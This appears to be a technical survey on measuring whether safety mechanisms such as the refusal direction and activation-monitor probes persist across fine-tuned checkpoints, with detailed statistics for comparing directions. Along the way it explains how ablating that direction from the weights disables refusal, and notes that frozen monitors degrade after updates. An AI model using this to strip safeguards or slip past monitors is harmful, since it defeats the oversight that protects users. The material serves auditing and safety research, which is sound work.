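# Testing whether a safety-relevant mechanism persists across model checkpoints

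## What it means to say that a mechanism persists

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its weights, a very large set of numbers, determine what it does. Developers change the weights throughout training, in later fine-tuning, and in updates after release. A *checkpoint* is a version of the weights saved at one point in training, or a released version that descends from another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, examine a checkpoint to find what produces a particular behaviour, such as refusing a dangerous request. Their findings hold for that checkpoint but may not hold for its successor, and people who ask whether they do often mean different things.

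Operators of deployed models already depend on whether a mechanism persists. Some safety systems include an activation monitor, a small classifier that takes the model's internal state as input and flags, for example, harmful requests or deceptive intent. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, observes that operators train such a monitor once and then leave it unchanged while the model is updated. In Duan's tests on two open-weight models, storing the weights at lower numerical precision made a monitor markedly worse in about 2% of cases, and fine-tuning did so in more than 40%. Auditors face the same problem over a longer period, since a developer may be serving a descendant of the audited checkpoint by the time the audit report is published. A safety argument that relies on an internal finding, such as that the model registers harmful requests as harmful, applies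 to the new version only if the finding still holds for that version.

### How one checkpoint descends from another

Training usually begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. This produces a base model. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model then learns to imitate example dialogues. Preference optimisation follows, often through direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the model learns to prefer the better of two candidate answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, for instance by passing an automatic check of a mathematical result.

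In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) documented this sequence for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI: up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of "midtraining" on selected data, an extension to longer texts, and then SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. They released the intermediate checkpoints as well as the final ones, which makes the family convenient for following a mechanism from stage to stage.

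The names of released models can mislead readers about how the models were trained. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) traces the lineage of 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints with seven billion weights each. The Instruct model's SFT stage started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, which had already learned to write long reasoning traces, while the RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. A comparison of Instruct-SFT with the base model therefore measures the combined effect of the Think and Instruct SFT stages, not the effect of the Instruct data alone.

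### The refusal direction

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, keeps a vector of numbers at every token position. This running vector, which every layer reads from and adds to, is the *residual stream*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write its value after layer ℓ as a sum:

h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), for k from 1 to ℓ

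Here h_0 is the vector for the input token, Attn_k is the vector added by layer k's attention heads, which carry information between positions, and MLP_k is the vector added by that layer's feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. The values of these vectors on a given prompt are the model's *activations*. A *direction* is a unit vector in this space that researchers take to represent a concept or a behaviour, and the dot product of an activation with the direction measures how strongly the concept is present.

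The best-known safety example is from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each class, and subtracted one average from the other. They then scaled the result to length one to get r̂, a *difference-in-means direction*. They computed a candidate at every layer and at each token position between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer, and kept the one that controlled refusal best on separate validation prompts.

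To test it they used two interventions. *Ablation* removes something from the computation; here it removes the component along r̂ from each activation x, at all layers and positions:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

This sharply reduced refusals on 100 harmful instructions in 13 chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. The unmodified models had refused nearly all of those instructions. *Steering* adds a vector to the activations to push behaviour one way. When Arditi and colleagues added the unscaled difference of means at a single layer, the models refused harmless requests. For example, one declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

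The "refusal direction" is named for its effect, and Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it might represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing with a simple name. There may also be more than one such direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports geometrically distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, although ablating one direction built from a mixture of 11 kinds suppressed refusal broadly, so the kinds share a substantial component. Barez and colleagues add that a direction which steers refusal need not be the only place where a model encodes it. This complicates any claim that the mechanism has changed, because if the old direction loses its effect in a new checkpoint, refusal may now depend on a structure that was already in the earlier checkpoint but that nobody had looked for.

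### Probes, dictionaries, circuits and patching

A *linear probe* is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and compares it with a threshold. For the refusal example, researchers would train it on activations labeled "harmful" or "harmless". The usual score is the *AUC*, the probability that the probe scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. A *frozen probe* is trained on one checkpoint and applied unchanged to another, while a *refit probe* is a new probe of the same kind trained on the later checkpoint. Because AUC depends only on ranking, it can miss changes in the probe's error rates at a fixed threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that benign released updates shifted the rate of false alarms at a fixed threshold while AUC changed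 little.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network, trained without labels, that represents each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then inspect these entries, called features, to see what activates them. For example, one feature might respond mainly to harmful requests. A variant called a crosscoder learns a single dictionary for two checkpoints.

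A *circuit* is a subgraph of the model's components and connections that reproduces most of one behaviour. It describes a computation, whereas directions, probes and dictionaries describe what the activations contain. Arditi and colleagues examined a piece of what might be the refusal circuit in a small Qwen chat model. They found that the eight attention heads that write most strongly along the refusal direction normally attend to the user's instruction. When the instruction was followed by a string designed to defeat refusal, the heads attended to that string instead.

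Researchers often test a proposed circuit by *activation patching*, which replaces an internal activation with one from another run and measures the change in output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the method with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher saves the activations from the Louvre prompt, runs the model on the Colosseum prompt with a chosen activation replaced by the saved one, and checks whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Patching changes only what differs between the two prompts, whereas ablation removes everything the activation carried. For refusal, the saved activation would come from a harmful request and go into a run on a similar harmless one. If the model now refuses, that activation was sufficient to produce refusal in this setting. Patching from harmless to harmful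 tests whether the activation was necessary. The two tests can disagree. If refusal requires two components together, restoring either one alone does not produce refusal, but corrupting either one prevents it. The two runs can also come from different checkpoints, provided their activations share a coordinate system.

### The inherited coordinate system

That proviso also applies to directions and probes, and it fails for independently trained models. The coordinates of the residual stream have no fixed meaning. If we multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by any rotation O, and every matrix that reads from it by the inverse rotation, the two cancel and the model computes exactly what it did before, provided the scale factors in its normalisation steps have first been folded into the neighbouring matrices. But the refusal direction changes from r̂ to O r̂, and the cosine between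 those two vectors can be anything from −1 to 1. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) catalogues these function-preserving changes, which also include reordering the neurons inside a feed-forward block and the attention heads within a layer.

Training from a random start settles arbitrarily on one of these equivalent arrangements. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine small Pythia models that differed only in their random seed. The rotation that best aligned one model's activations with another's looked random. Its distance from "no rotation" averaged 31.99, and the expected distance for a random rotation in 512 dimensions is 32.00. In most layers, an SAE trained on one model reconstructed another's activations worse than guessing their mean would. After the aligning rotation, the same SAE explained 85 to 99% of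 the variance. These models have only 70 million weights each, and McCann names replication above ten billion as the main open test.

A child checkpoint starts from its parent's weights, and ordinary fine-tuning changes them only slightly. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, measured the cosine between the weights of base models and their instruction-tuned versions in eight pairs from four families. The cosine, averaged over layers, exceeded 0.99 in every pair. A control shows that this closeness comes from descent, since similar function alone would not produce it. Wang randomly reordered the 8,960 neurons in one feed-forward block of a Qwen model. The block's output stayed the same up to rounding error, but its cosine with the instruction-tuned block fell from about 1.000 to 0.002.

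Inheritance weakens with enough further training. The Qwen models for code and mathematics were trained from the general base models through heavy continued pretraining, and Wang found cosines with the parent of only 0.52 to 0.75. McCann saw a similar drift within a single pretraining run. An SAE trained on activations from step 3,000 failed outright at step 143,000, and a rotation restored most of its accuracy. Researchers can therefore usually compare a base model with its chat version coordinate by coordinate, but they may need to align early and late pretraining checkpoints first for the comparison to be meaningful.

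A mechanism can be disabled even when the weights barely change. Arditi and colleagues permanently disabled refusal by subtracting the refusal direction from every matrix that writes to the residual stream. If a matrix's weights are spread evenly over 4,096 output dimensions, the edited matrix has a cosine similarity of about 0.9999 with the original.

### Four claims that can come apart

When someone says that the refusal mechanism "is still there" after an update, the sentence can carry any of these meanings:

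| Claim | In the refusal example | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The information is still present | The child's activations still distinguish harmful from harmless requests | A refit probe |
| It is encoded in the same place | They do so along the parent's direction | The parent's direction or a frozen probe, applied unchanged |
| It is still used | Removing the distinction still stops the child from refusing | Ablation, steering or patching in the child |
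| The behaviour is unchanged | The child refuses the same requests as the parent | Comparison of outputs |

In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) grade claims about features on a finer scale of six levels. At the lowest level, the activations carry some statistical trace of the feature, so a decoder that reads them predicts the feature better than a predictor that ignores them. At the highest, an explanation in terms of features correctly predicts how the model's internal state and behaviour would change in hypothetical cases it was not fitted to. They caution that a claim at one level does not necessarily imply a claim at another, so evidence for one cannot replace evidence for another.

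In Duan's study, probes refit after fine-tuning recovered most of the accuracy that frozen probes had lost, which means that the information had survived but its representation had shifted away from the one the frozen probes were fitted to.

A model can also represent information without using it in its answer. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested six base models and their post-trained versions on whether statements, some of them negated, were true. Probes recovered the truth almost perfectly from every model, but several base models did not use it in their answers until post-training corrected this. When the models instead judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text, post-training on average made their answers worse, although probes could still separate the texts well. A refit probe would have shown no change in either case.

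*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives another example, from reinforcement learning on code. Over 2,400 training steps, one Olmo model's accuracy at recalling information from its prompt fell from 0.59 to 0.51, while a refit probe for that information showed no trend. As the paper notes, failing to detect a trend is weak evidence of constancy.

Behaviour can also stay the same while the computation differs. McCann trained pairs of tiny transformers on sequences of brackets, and in three of four pairs the two models gave almost identical outputs. Yet how much each component mattered in one model only loosely predicted how much its counterpart mattered in the other, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.69. Neither model in a pair was trained from the other, so the result shows only that matching outputs do not establish that two models compute them the same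 way.

The same measurement can support different conclusions about whether a mechanism persists, depending on the exact claim being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) took a direction that indicates whether a model is being tested and compared it across Olmo's training stages. The directions from the SFT, DPO and Think checkpoints had cosine similarities of at least 0.998 with one another, but the base model's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.72 with theirs at the 7B size. The paper calls the base direction distinct but also concludes that post-training stabilised a direction already present in the base model, and a similarity of 0.72 is consistent with both descriptions.

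Researchers use five standards to decide whether a mechanism persists. The strictest geometric standard requires the same direction, so a vector extracted afresh from the child must have a high cosine with the parent's compared with chance. A looser one requires the same subspace, so a mechanism spread over several directions counts as preserved if the child's directions span roughly the same space, even when no single vector matches. The dictionary standard requires a learned feature in an SAE or crosscoder to match across the two checkpoints. The probe standard requires a classifier trained on the parent to still separate the classes when applied unchanged to the child. The causal standard requires the same effect under intervention, so ablating or adding the parent's refusal direction in the child must change refusal about as much as ablating or adding the child's own direction does.

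## Comparing directions by cosine similarity

To apply the same-direction standard, a researcher uses the same procedure to extract a direction from each checkpoint, then computes the cosine between the two. Both vectors have length one, so the cosine equals their dot product. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite.

The test takes little compute because it needs only forward passes over a few dozen prompts, with no training or text generation. It gives one number per layer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) timed a similar test in *RAS*. They score a checkpoint by the average cosine between its activations on harmful prompts and the refusal directions of the official chat model in the same family. After the initial setup, scoring one more Gemma checkpoint took about 41 seconds, whereas generating and judging its answers to a benchmark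 of harmful requests took 6,310 seconds. For Llama, the times were about 90 and 572 seconds. Across 18 held-out variants of three models, the score correlated at 0.934 with the share of harmful requests that the variant did not comply with. The sample includes many variants whose makers had deliberately removed refusal, which makes a strong correlation easier to obtain.

There is also reason to expect a direction that keeps its orientation to keep its function. Ordinary fine-tuning barely changes the weights, so the child's later layers process the residual stream with nearly the same matrices. The direction therefore reaches the same components and should affect them in the same way. A high cosine is also unlikely to arise by chance, because unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost never closely aligned.

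*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, for example, computed evaluation-awareness directions for checkpoints in the Olmo 3 family. Each was a difference-in-means direction from the last-token activations on 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one was worded as a request from a real user and the other as a test by an AI evaluator. At the best layer, the cosines among the post-trained checkpoints were at least 0.998 in both the 7B and 32B models. The cosines between the base model and its post-trained checkpoints were lower, at 0.72 for 7B and 0.83 for 32B. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) similarly reports that, in released OLMo checkpoints from SFT onward, the refusal directions stay highly aligned with the final model's across layers.

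A stable direction does not guarantee stable behaviour, though. In those OLMo checkpoints, ablating the direction reduced refusal much less at the SFT stage than at later stages. Two of the Llama variants that Huang and colleagues used for calibration had nearly the same alignment on direct harmful requests (0.064 and 0.074), but one complied with 94% of the benchmark's requests and the other with 28%. Even as a measure of geometry alone, a cosine is hard to interpret without knowing what value to expect if the directions were unrelated and what value to expect if they were identical.

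### The chance distribution

Suppose the child's direction is independent of the parent's and equally likely to point anywhere in d dimensions. If we choose coordinates in which the parent's direction is the first axis, the cosine t is the first coordinate of a random unit vector.

The unit vectors whose first coordinate equals t form a smaller sphere of radius √(1 − t²). Its surface area is proportional to (1 − t²)^((d−2)/2). The thin band of the unit sphere between t and t + dt lies at a slant, so its width is dt/√(1 − t²). Multiplying area by width gives the density of the cosine:

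f(t) ∝ (1 − t²)^((d−3)/2), for −1 ≤ t ≤ 1

*Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) equivalently states that the angle θ between two random vectors has density proportional to (sin θ)^(d−2). Substituting t = cos θ turns one formula into the other.

The mean is 0, because t and −t are equally likely. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1, and all d coordinates have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. Because the mean is 0, this average is the variance. When d is large, (1 − t²)^((d−3)/2) is close to e^(−dt²/2), which is the shape of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√d.

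Many models with seven or eight billion weights have a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. Cosines between random directions in that space have a standard deviation of 1/64, or 0.0156, and 95% of them fall between −0.031 and 0.031. A cosine beyond ±0.1 would occur less than once in a billion draws. A researcher who searches many candidates for a match needs a higher threshold. If she compares the parent's direction with 16,384 candidates, such as the entries in a dictionary of that size, the highest cosine will be about 0.06 by chance. The threshold rises slowly with the size of the search. In the limit law Cai and colleagues derive for the closest pair among n random vectors in d dimensions, the largest cosine grows only as √(log n / d).

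Measurements on real models agree with the formula when one of the vectors is random. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports cosines of 0 ± 0.02 between random vectors and a direction for declining to answer in Qwen3-4B, whose residual stream has 2,560 dimensions, and 1/√2560 is 0.0198. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) compares refusal directions in the 5,120-dimensional QwQ-32B with the vectors that individual neurons write to the residual stream. The mean absolute cosine over all neurons was 0.012, compared with 0.011 expected by chance. The paper uses the 99.9th percentile of the cosines observed in each layer, rather than the formula, to decide which neurons are strongly aligned, because the spread differed between layers.

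### Why random vectors are too easy to beat

Other researchers do take their threshold from the formula. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) counts a cosine as above baseline if it exceeds 2/√d. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses 3/√d, which is 0.108 for its 768-dimensional embeddings.

A cosine above such a threshold rules out very little, because it rejects only the combined hypothesis that the directions are unrelated and that they were equally likely to point anywhere. The second part is false for language models. Their activations vary far more along some dimensions than along others, and this unevenness affects any direction computed from them.

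We can work out what chance gives in that case. Let S be the covariance matrix of the activations, and take two groups of prompts that do not differ systematically. The difference between the two group means is then roughly normal, with a covariance proportional to S. Scaled to length one, it has the same distribution as

u = S^(1/2) z / |S^(1/2) z|

where z is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. A second direction v, from fresh prompts, uses an independent vector z′. Their cosine is

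u · v = zᵀSz′ / √(zᵀSz · z′ᵀSz′)

The numerator has mean 0 and variance tr(S²), where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Each of the two factors under the root is close to tr(S) when no few dimensions dominate. Hence

E[(u · v)²] ≈ tr(S²) / (tr S)² = 1/d_eff

*Trainability Beyond Linearity in Variational Quantum Objectives* (2026) gives this derivation for quantum computing, but it applies equally well elsewhere. Here d_eff is the *effective dimension*, the number of equal-variance dimensions that would give the same spread of cosines. If r dimensions have equal variance and the rest have none, d_eff is r. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) uses the same quantity under its other common name, the participation ratio.

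The effective dimension can be far smaller than the number of coordinates. If the variance along the i-th principal axis of a 4,096-dimensional space falls off as 1/i, the effective dimension is about 48. If the variance falls off as 1/i², the effective dimension is 2.5.

With an effective dimension of 50, the standard deviation of a chance cosine is 0.14 and the 5% threshold is near 0.28, about nine times the threshold for random vectors in 4,096 dimensions. If the 50 dimensions are equally important, the best of 16,384 candidates would reach roughly 0.5 by chance. A paper that reports a cosine of 0.25 as sixteen standard deviations above chance may therefore be reporting a chance result. When one or two dimensions hold most of the variance, the chance distribution is no longer approximately normal, so it is safer to simulate many pairs of u and v and read the threshold from them. If parent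 and child have different covariances, S_p and S_c, the same argument gives tr(S_p S_c) / (tr S_p · tr S_c) for the variance of the chance cosine.

Researchers can also estimate the effective dimension from the cosines themselves, as one divided by their variance. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) does this for directions in the space of a model's weights. A random vector of plus and minus signs gave an effective dimension of about 10 billion, close to the number of trained weights, as the formula for random vectors predicts. But the cosines for that vector were three to four orders of magnitude smaller than those for every direction built from real text. Almost any direction with real content would therefore have larger cosines than a random vector in such a test.

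After this correction, the Olmo base model's cosine of 0.72 is still about five standard deviations above chance if the effective dimension is 50. It would be unremarkable only if the effective dimension were about six. The base and post-trained directions are therefore probably related, but *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* does not report the covariance needed to check this.

### Centring and rescaling

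Researchers often preprocess activations before they compare them, and some of these steps change the cosine.

One correction is to subtract the mean activation. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, measured the average cosine between randomly chosen hidden states in text, speech and image models. In almost every transformer, some layers had an average well above that of evenly spread vectors. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors* found an average cosine of about 0.75 between random activations of the same kind in the middle layers of UniAR, an image and text model. A common reason is that all the activations share a large offset from the origin. Godey and colleagues cite earlier work in which subtracting the mean removed nearly all of the effect, but in some of the models they tested, the size of the offset did not track the average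 cosine.

Centring does not change the cosine between two difference-in-means directions, because subtracting one mean from another cancels the offset. The offset does affect cosines between an activation and a direction, such as those in *RAS*, and it also affects the effective dimension. If random activations have an average cosine of 0.75, and we scale them to length one without centring them, the formula for d_eff gives a value below two because the offset dominates. The covariance S must therefore come from centred activations.

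Centring activations does not spread them evenly across directions. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) points out that the average cosine between random activations is zero whenever their mean is zero, whatever the shape of the distribution. An average near zero after centring therefore does not justify using 1/√d as the chance level.

Rescaling coordinates has a larger effect on the comparison of directions. For example, if the parent's difference of means is (10, 1) and the child's is (10, −1), their cosine is 0.98 even though the second coordinate has reversed sign. If the first coordinate is larger only because it has ten times the spread of the second, dividing it by ten gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0.

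*Whitening* extends this to all dimensions at once by transforming the activations so that their covariance matrix S becomes the identity. For unscaled difference vectors r_p and r_c, the dot product r_p · r_c becomes r_pᵀS⁻¹r_c, and the lengths change correspondingly. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) recommends whitening for tests of bias in word embeddings, on the grounds that high-variance directions dominate the raw cosine and mask differences elsewhere. The problem also occurs in current language models. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) reports an absolute cosine of 0.90 between distinct difference-in-means directions for "ethics" and "moral" in a Qwen model. The cosine was high because of a few dimensions with extremely large values, known as massive activations. The paper applies a milder correction than whitening, dividing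 each dimension by its standard deviation.

Whitening magnifies the dimensions with the least variance, where a small sample gives mostly noise. A sample smaller than the number of dimensions does not determine S⁻¹. The researcher should also apply the same transformation to both checkpoints. If each checkpoint is whitened with its own covariance, a change in covariance alone can alter the cosine between two directions that have not changed. It is sensible to report both the raw and the standardised cosine, because a large gap between them means that a few dimensions largely determine the result.

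### Stricter nulls

Random vectors are the weakest of several possible comparisons. The table lists four in order of strictness.

| Comparison directions | How to obtain them | What a clearly higher safety cosine rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | Draw them uniformly from all d dimensions | The child's direction is unrelated to the parent's and could point anywhere |
| Covariance-matched vectors | Draw them from a normal distribution with the activations' covariance | The directions agree only because both lie in the dimensions that vary most |
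| Shuffled labels | Reassign "harmful" and "harmless" at random, separately in each checkpoint, and extract again | The labels contribute nothing to the agreement |
| Control directions | Extract a direction for an unrelated distinction from both checkpoints | Training preserved every distinction equally well |

*Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* (2026) calls an excess over random vectors weak evidence by itself, because random vectors have none of the structure of real data. It mainly compares against covariance-matched vectors, and it describes how errors in the estimated covariance bias the result. With few samples, the measured covariance is more uneven than the true one. This makes the null distribution too wide, so real persistence may go undetected. In the extreme case, 22 prompts span at most 21 dimensions after centring. A common fix is to shrink the estimate towards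 an even covariance, but this can make the null too narrow, so that chance agreement is mistaken for persistence.

Massive activations can make covariance-matched random vectors useless as a null. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments* found that when a few dimensions dominate the covariance, nearly all the random draws align with those dimensions. Its test measured how much of a direction lay inside a subspace, and the null was so close to the maximum that no real direction could exceed it. According to the paper, this happens without any visible error in the Llama and Qwen models that most researchers use. Failing to beat such a null is not evidence that a mechanism has changed. The paper recommends standardising each dimension, estimating the scale from activations with the same format and token position as the test prompts, and leaving out the tokens that carry the extreme values.

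Shuffled labels avoid the need to model the activations at all. The researcher keeps the same prompts and the same extraction procedure, but breaks the link between prompt and label. *SteerCheck* (2026), a method for auditing steering vectors, does this for paired prompts by flipping signs at random:

v = (1/n) Σ ε_i d_i

Here d_i is the difference in activations within pair i, and ε_i is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The paper also uses two other nulls, random vectors and random directions within the span of the top eight principal components. Sign flipping was designated the strongest of the three before the experiment was run.

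Flipped directions are still partly aligned with the real direction. Each pair's difference is d_i = r + e_i, where r is the contrast shared by all pairs and e_i is specific to that pair. Random signs shrink both parts by about the same factor, √n, so the squared cosine between a flipped direction v and r is typically around |r|² / (|r|² + |e|²), where |e|² is the average squared length of the pair-specific part. Adding more pairs does not reduce it. If the two parts are equally long, a flipped direction typically has a cosine of about ±0.7 with the real one. *SteerCheck* measured this leftover alignment and notes that it does not by itself invalidate the test. It makes the test conservative, because the null widens as the real contrast becomes more consistent.

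When comparing two checkpoints, the shuffled-label baseline depends on whether the researcher shuffles the labels separately for each checkpoint or applies the same shuffle to both. Separate shuffles estimate the chance level for unrelated directions, and their cosines centre on zero. A shared shuffle measures how little the activations moved overall. If fine-tuning had left the activations unchanged, parent and child would yield the same vector under every shared labelling, and every shuffled cosine would be 1. After a light fine-tune, each prompt's activation moves only slightly, so the shuffled directions could easily agree at 0.98 even though their labels are meaningless. This baseline is useful for testing whether training preserved the safety contrast better than arbitrary contrasts among the same prompts.

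Control directions set a more realistic standard than directions computed from meaningless labels, because the model represents the distinction they are based on. A researcher studying refusal might use the difference between questions about cooking and questions about sport, with the same number of prompts, layer, token position and chat format as for refusal. The control contrast should be about as strong as the refusal contrast, since weak contrasts give noisier directions.

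Suppose the refusal direction has a cosine similarity of 0.99 between the parent and child checkpoints, and so do ten control directions. The refusal direction has persisted, but so has everything else the researcher measured, and the obvious explanation is a small update. Controls also help to interpret a low cosine. If the refusal direction and the controls all drop to 0.72, general drift accounts for the fall. If the refusal direction drops to 0.72 but the controls stay at 0.95, training changed the refusal direction selectively.

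Controls can also show whether agreement comes from a shared prompt template. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) examines whether models represent refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety similarly. It uses 213 matched sets of prompts, each with controls for both kinds of refusal. In all layers, the control prompts resembled each other more than the refusal prompts did, so shared wording had not made the two kinds of refusal look unusually alike.

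### The repeat cosine

The opposite reference point is the cosine expected when nothing has changed. It is less than 1 because each direction is estimated from a limited set of prompts. It can be measured with the *repeat cosine*, which is the cosine between two estimates of the same direction in the same checkpoint, made from separate sets of prompts.

Huang and colleagues measured it for refusal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They wrote four new prompt sets to add to their original one, each with 11 safe and 11 unsafe prompts, extracted a direction from each set, and averaged the cosines over layers 22 to 30. The ten possible pairs of sets had a mean cosine of 0.939, with a standard deviation of 0.037 and a range from 0.888 to 0.974. If an auditor used one of these sets on the parent and another on the child, a cosine of 0.93 would not be evidence of change. The standard deviation is a rough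 guide because the ten values come from only five sets and are not independent.

The size of the prompt set matters in a predictable way. With n prompts per class, the estimated difference of means is the true difference r plus noise whose expected squared length is 2 tr(S)/n, taking S as the covariance within each class. Since the noise in two separate estimates is independent,

repeat cosine ≈ |r|² / (|r|² + 2 tr(S)/n)

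If sampling noise caused the whole shortfall in *RAS*, using 44 prompts per class would raise the repeat cosine from 0.939 to about 0.984, and reaching 0.998 would take around 360 per class. But some of the shortfall may come from differences between the sets in the kind of request they contain, which more prompts of the same kind would not remove.

Cosine similarities between refusal directions vary widely in other measurements. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports a mean cosine of 0.96 between a fixed reference direction and directions from 100 small random samples. If that reference is nearly free of noise, two of the small-sample directions would have a cosine of only about 0.96², or 0.92, with each other. When the reference came from 32 refused harmful prompts and 32 answered harmless ones, directions from equally small samples of a different prompt pool reached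 a cosine of only 0.84 with it.

Estimation noise also varies by layer. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compares refusal directions between base and post-trained versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models at every layer, and checks their stability by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the same prompts with replacement. The bootstrap cosines stayed above 0.9, except in the early-to-middle layers of post-trained Qwen3-8B models, where they were between 0.7 and 0.8. Directions estimated from entirely separate prompts would probably agree less, because two bootstrap samples share many prompts. In those Qwen layers, estimation noise alone could produce a cosine of 0.75 between parent and child. Researchers would miss this if they used a single repeat cosine for the whole model. They could also miss it if they measured the repeat cosine only for the parent, since the child's direction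 may be noisier. They can correct for the noise in both directions once they have measured both.

A repeat cosine also assumes that both directions were extracted with the same method. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) built directions for the same behaviour in several ways. Two methods that both subtract mean activations, but use different example texts, produced directions with a cosine of 0.80 in Gemma-3 12B, 0.26 in Gemma-3 4B and −0.01 in Qwen-3.5 9B. Directions found by optimisation were nearly perpendicular to both, with absolute cosines of at most 0.04, yet steered behaviour comparably. A low cosine between a published direction for the parent and a newly computed one for the child may therefore reflect only a change of method.

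### When both checkpoints see the same prompts

Most comparisons use the same prompts for parent and child. This controls for content, but it also gives both estimates much of the same sampling error. If the harmful prompts in a small set happen to be longer than the harmless ones, both directions will partly represent length.

The parent's estimated direction is r_p + e_p and the child's is r_c + e_c, where r is the true direction and e is sampling error. Their dot product includes e_p · e_c. This term averages zero when the checkpoints are given separate prompts, but it is usually positive when they share prompts, because a prompt's quirks affect related checkpoints similarly. For example, if the true directions are perpendicular and both estimates have the same error, equal in length to each true direction and perpendicular to both, the measured cosine is 0.5 instead of 0. Extraction always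 returns a vector, even if the model does not represent the distinction being tested. If neither checkpoint represents it, the estimates contain only the shared error, and the measured cosine can be close to 1.

The inflation is small when the contrast is strong. At the noise level implied by the repeat cosine in *RAS*, a true cosine of 0.90 would be measured as about 0.91 with shared prompts and 0.85 with separate ones. Huang and colleagues also measured a related effect of reusing prompts within one checkpoint. The average alignment between activations and a refusal direction was 0.298 when they used the same prompt set for extraction and scoring, and 0.287 when they used different sets.

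A better design splits the prompts into halves A and B and extracts a direction from each half in each checkpoint. Comparing A with B inside one checkpoint gives the repeat cosine. Comparing the parent's A with the child's B measures agreement between checkpoints without shared error, and comparing A with A across checkpoints shows how much the shared prompts add to the cosine. All four directions come from activations already collected, so the design adds negligible computation.

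The evaluation-awareness figures show why the split is worth making. The same 16 pairs produced the direction in every Olmo checkpoint, and the paper reports neither a null nor a repeat cosine for the comparison between stages. Judging by the refusal measurements, separate samples of that size would probably give a cosine lower than the reported 0.998, though matched pairs remove some noise that unpaired prompts do not. The figure shows that the post-trained checkpoints respond almost identically to these 16 contrasts, but not that they share a general direction for evaluation to within 0.002.

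Sampling error is a less likely explanation for the cosine of 0.72 between the 7B base model and its descendants, because shared prompts tend to raise the cosine. A difference in format could still explain part of the gap. The researchers read the activation at the last token after applying each model's chat template, and they ran the base model in direct generation and the post-trained reasoning models in reasoning mode. Extracting control directions from the same checkpoints in the same formats would show how much of the gap is specific to evaluation awareness.

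## Comparing subspaces and whole representations

The cosine between the parent's direction and the child's can be low even when training has not moved the mechanism. Suppose refusal occupies a plane, with one axis for "this is harmful" and a perpendicular axis for "I am unable to do this". The parent uses both axes, but it responds to the researcher's test prompts only along the first. If fine-tuning adds an equally strong response along the second, the child's difference of means lies halfway between the two axes. Its cosine with the parent's direction is 0.71, although both directions lie in the same plane.

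Comparing subspaces also avoids relying on an arbitrary choice of axes. When two directions in a plane are about equally strong, sampling error largely determines which axes an extraction method returns, so a second run may return different axes for the same plane. Learned dictionaries have a similar problem, since individual features can differ between training runs while the subspace they span is reproducible.

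### Eleven kinds of refusal

Refusal seems to occupy several directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* sorted prompts into 11 categories, including hate speech, help with crimes, incomplete questions, and questions that treat the model as a person. It extracted a difference-in-means direction for each category, using 32 prompts that should be declined and 32 benign ones. Directions from separate samples of the same category typically had cosines of at least 0.95 in Gemma-2-9B. Cosines between categories were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. An auditor who extracted the parent's direction from hate speech and the child's from incomplete questions could therefore measure a cosine of 0.5 even if the two checkpoints were identical.

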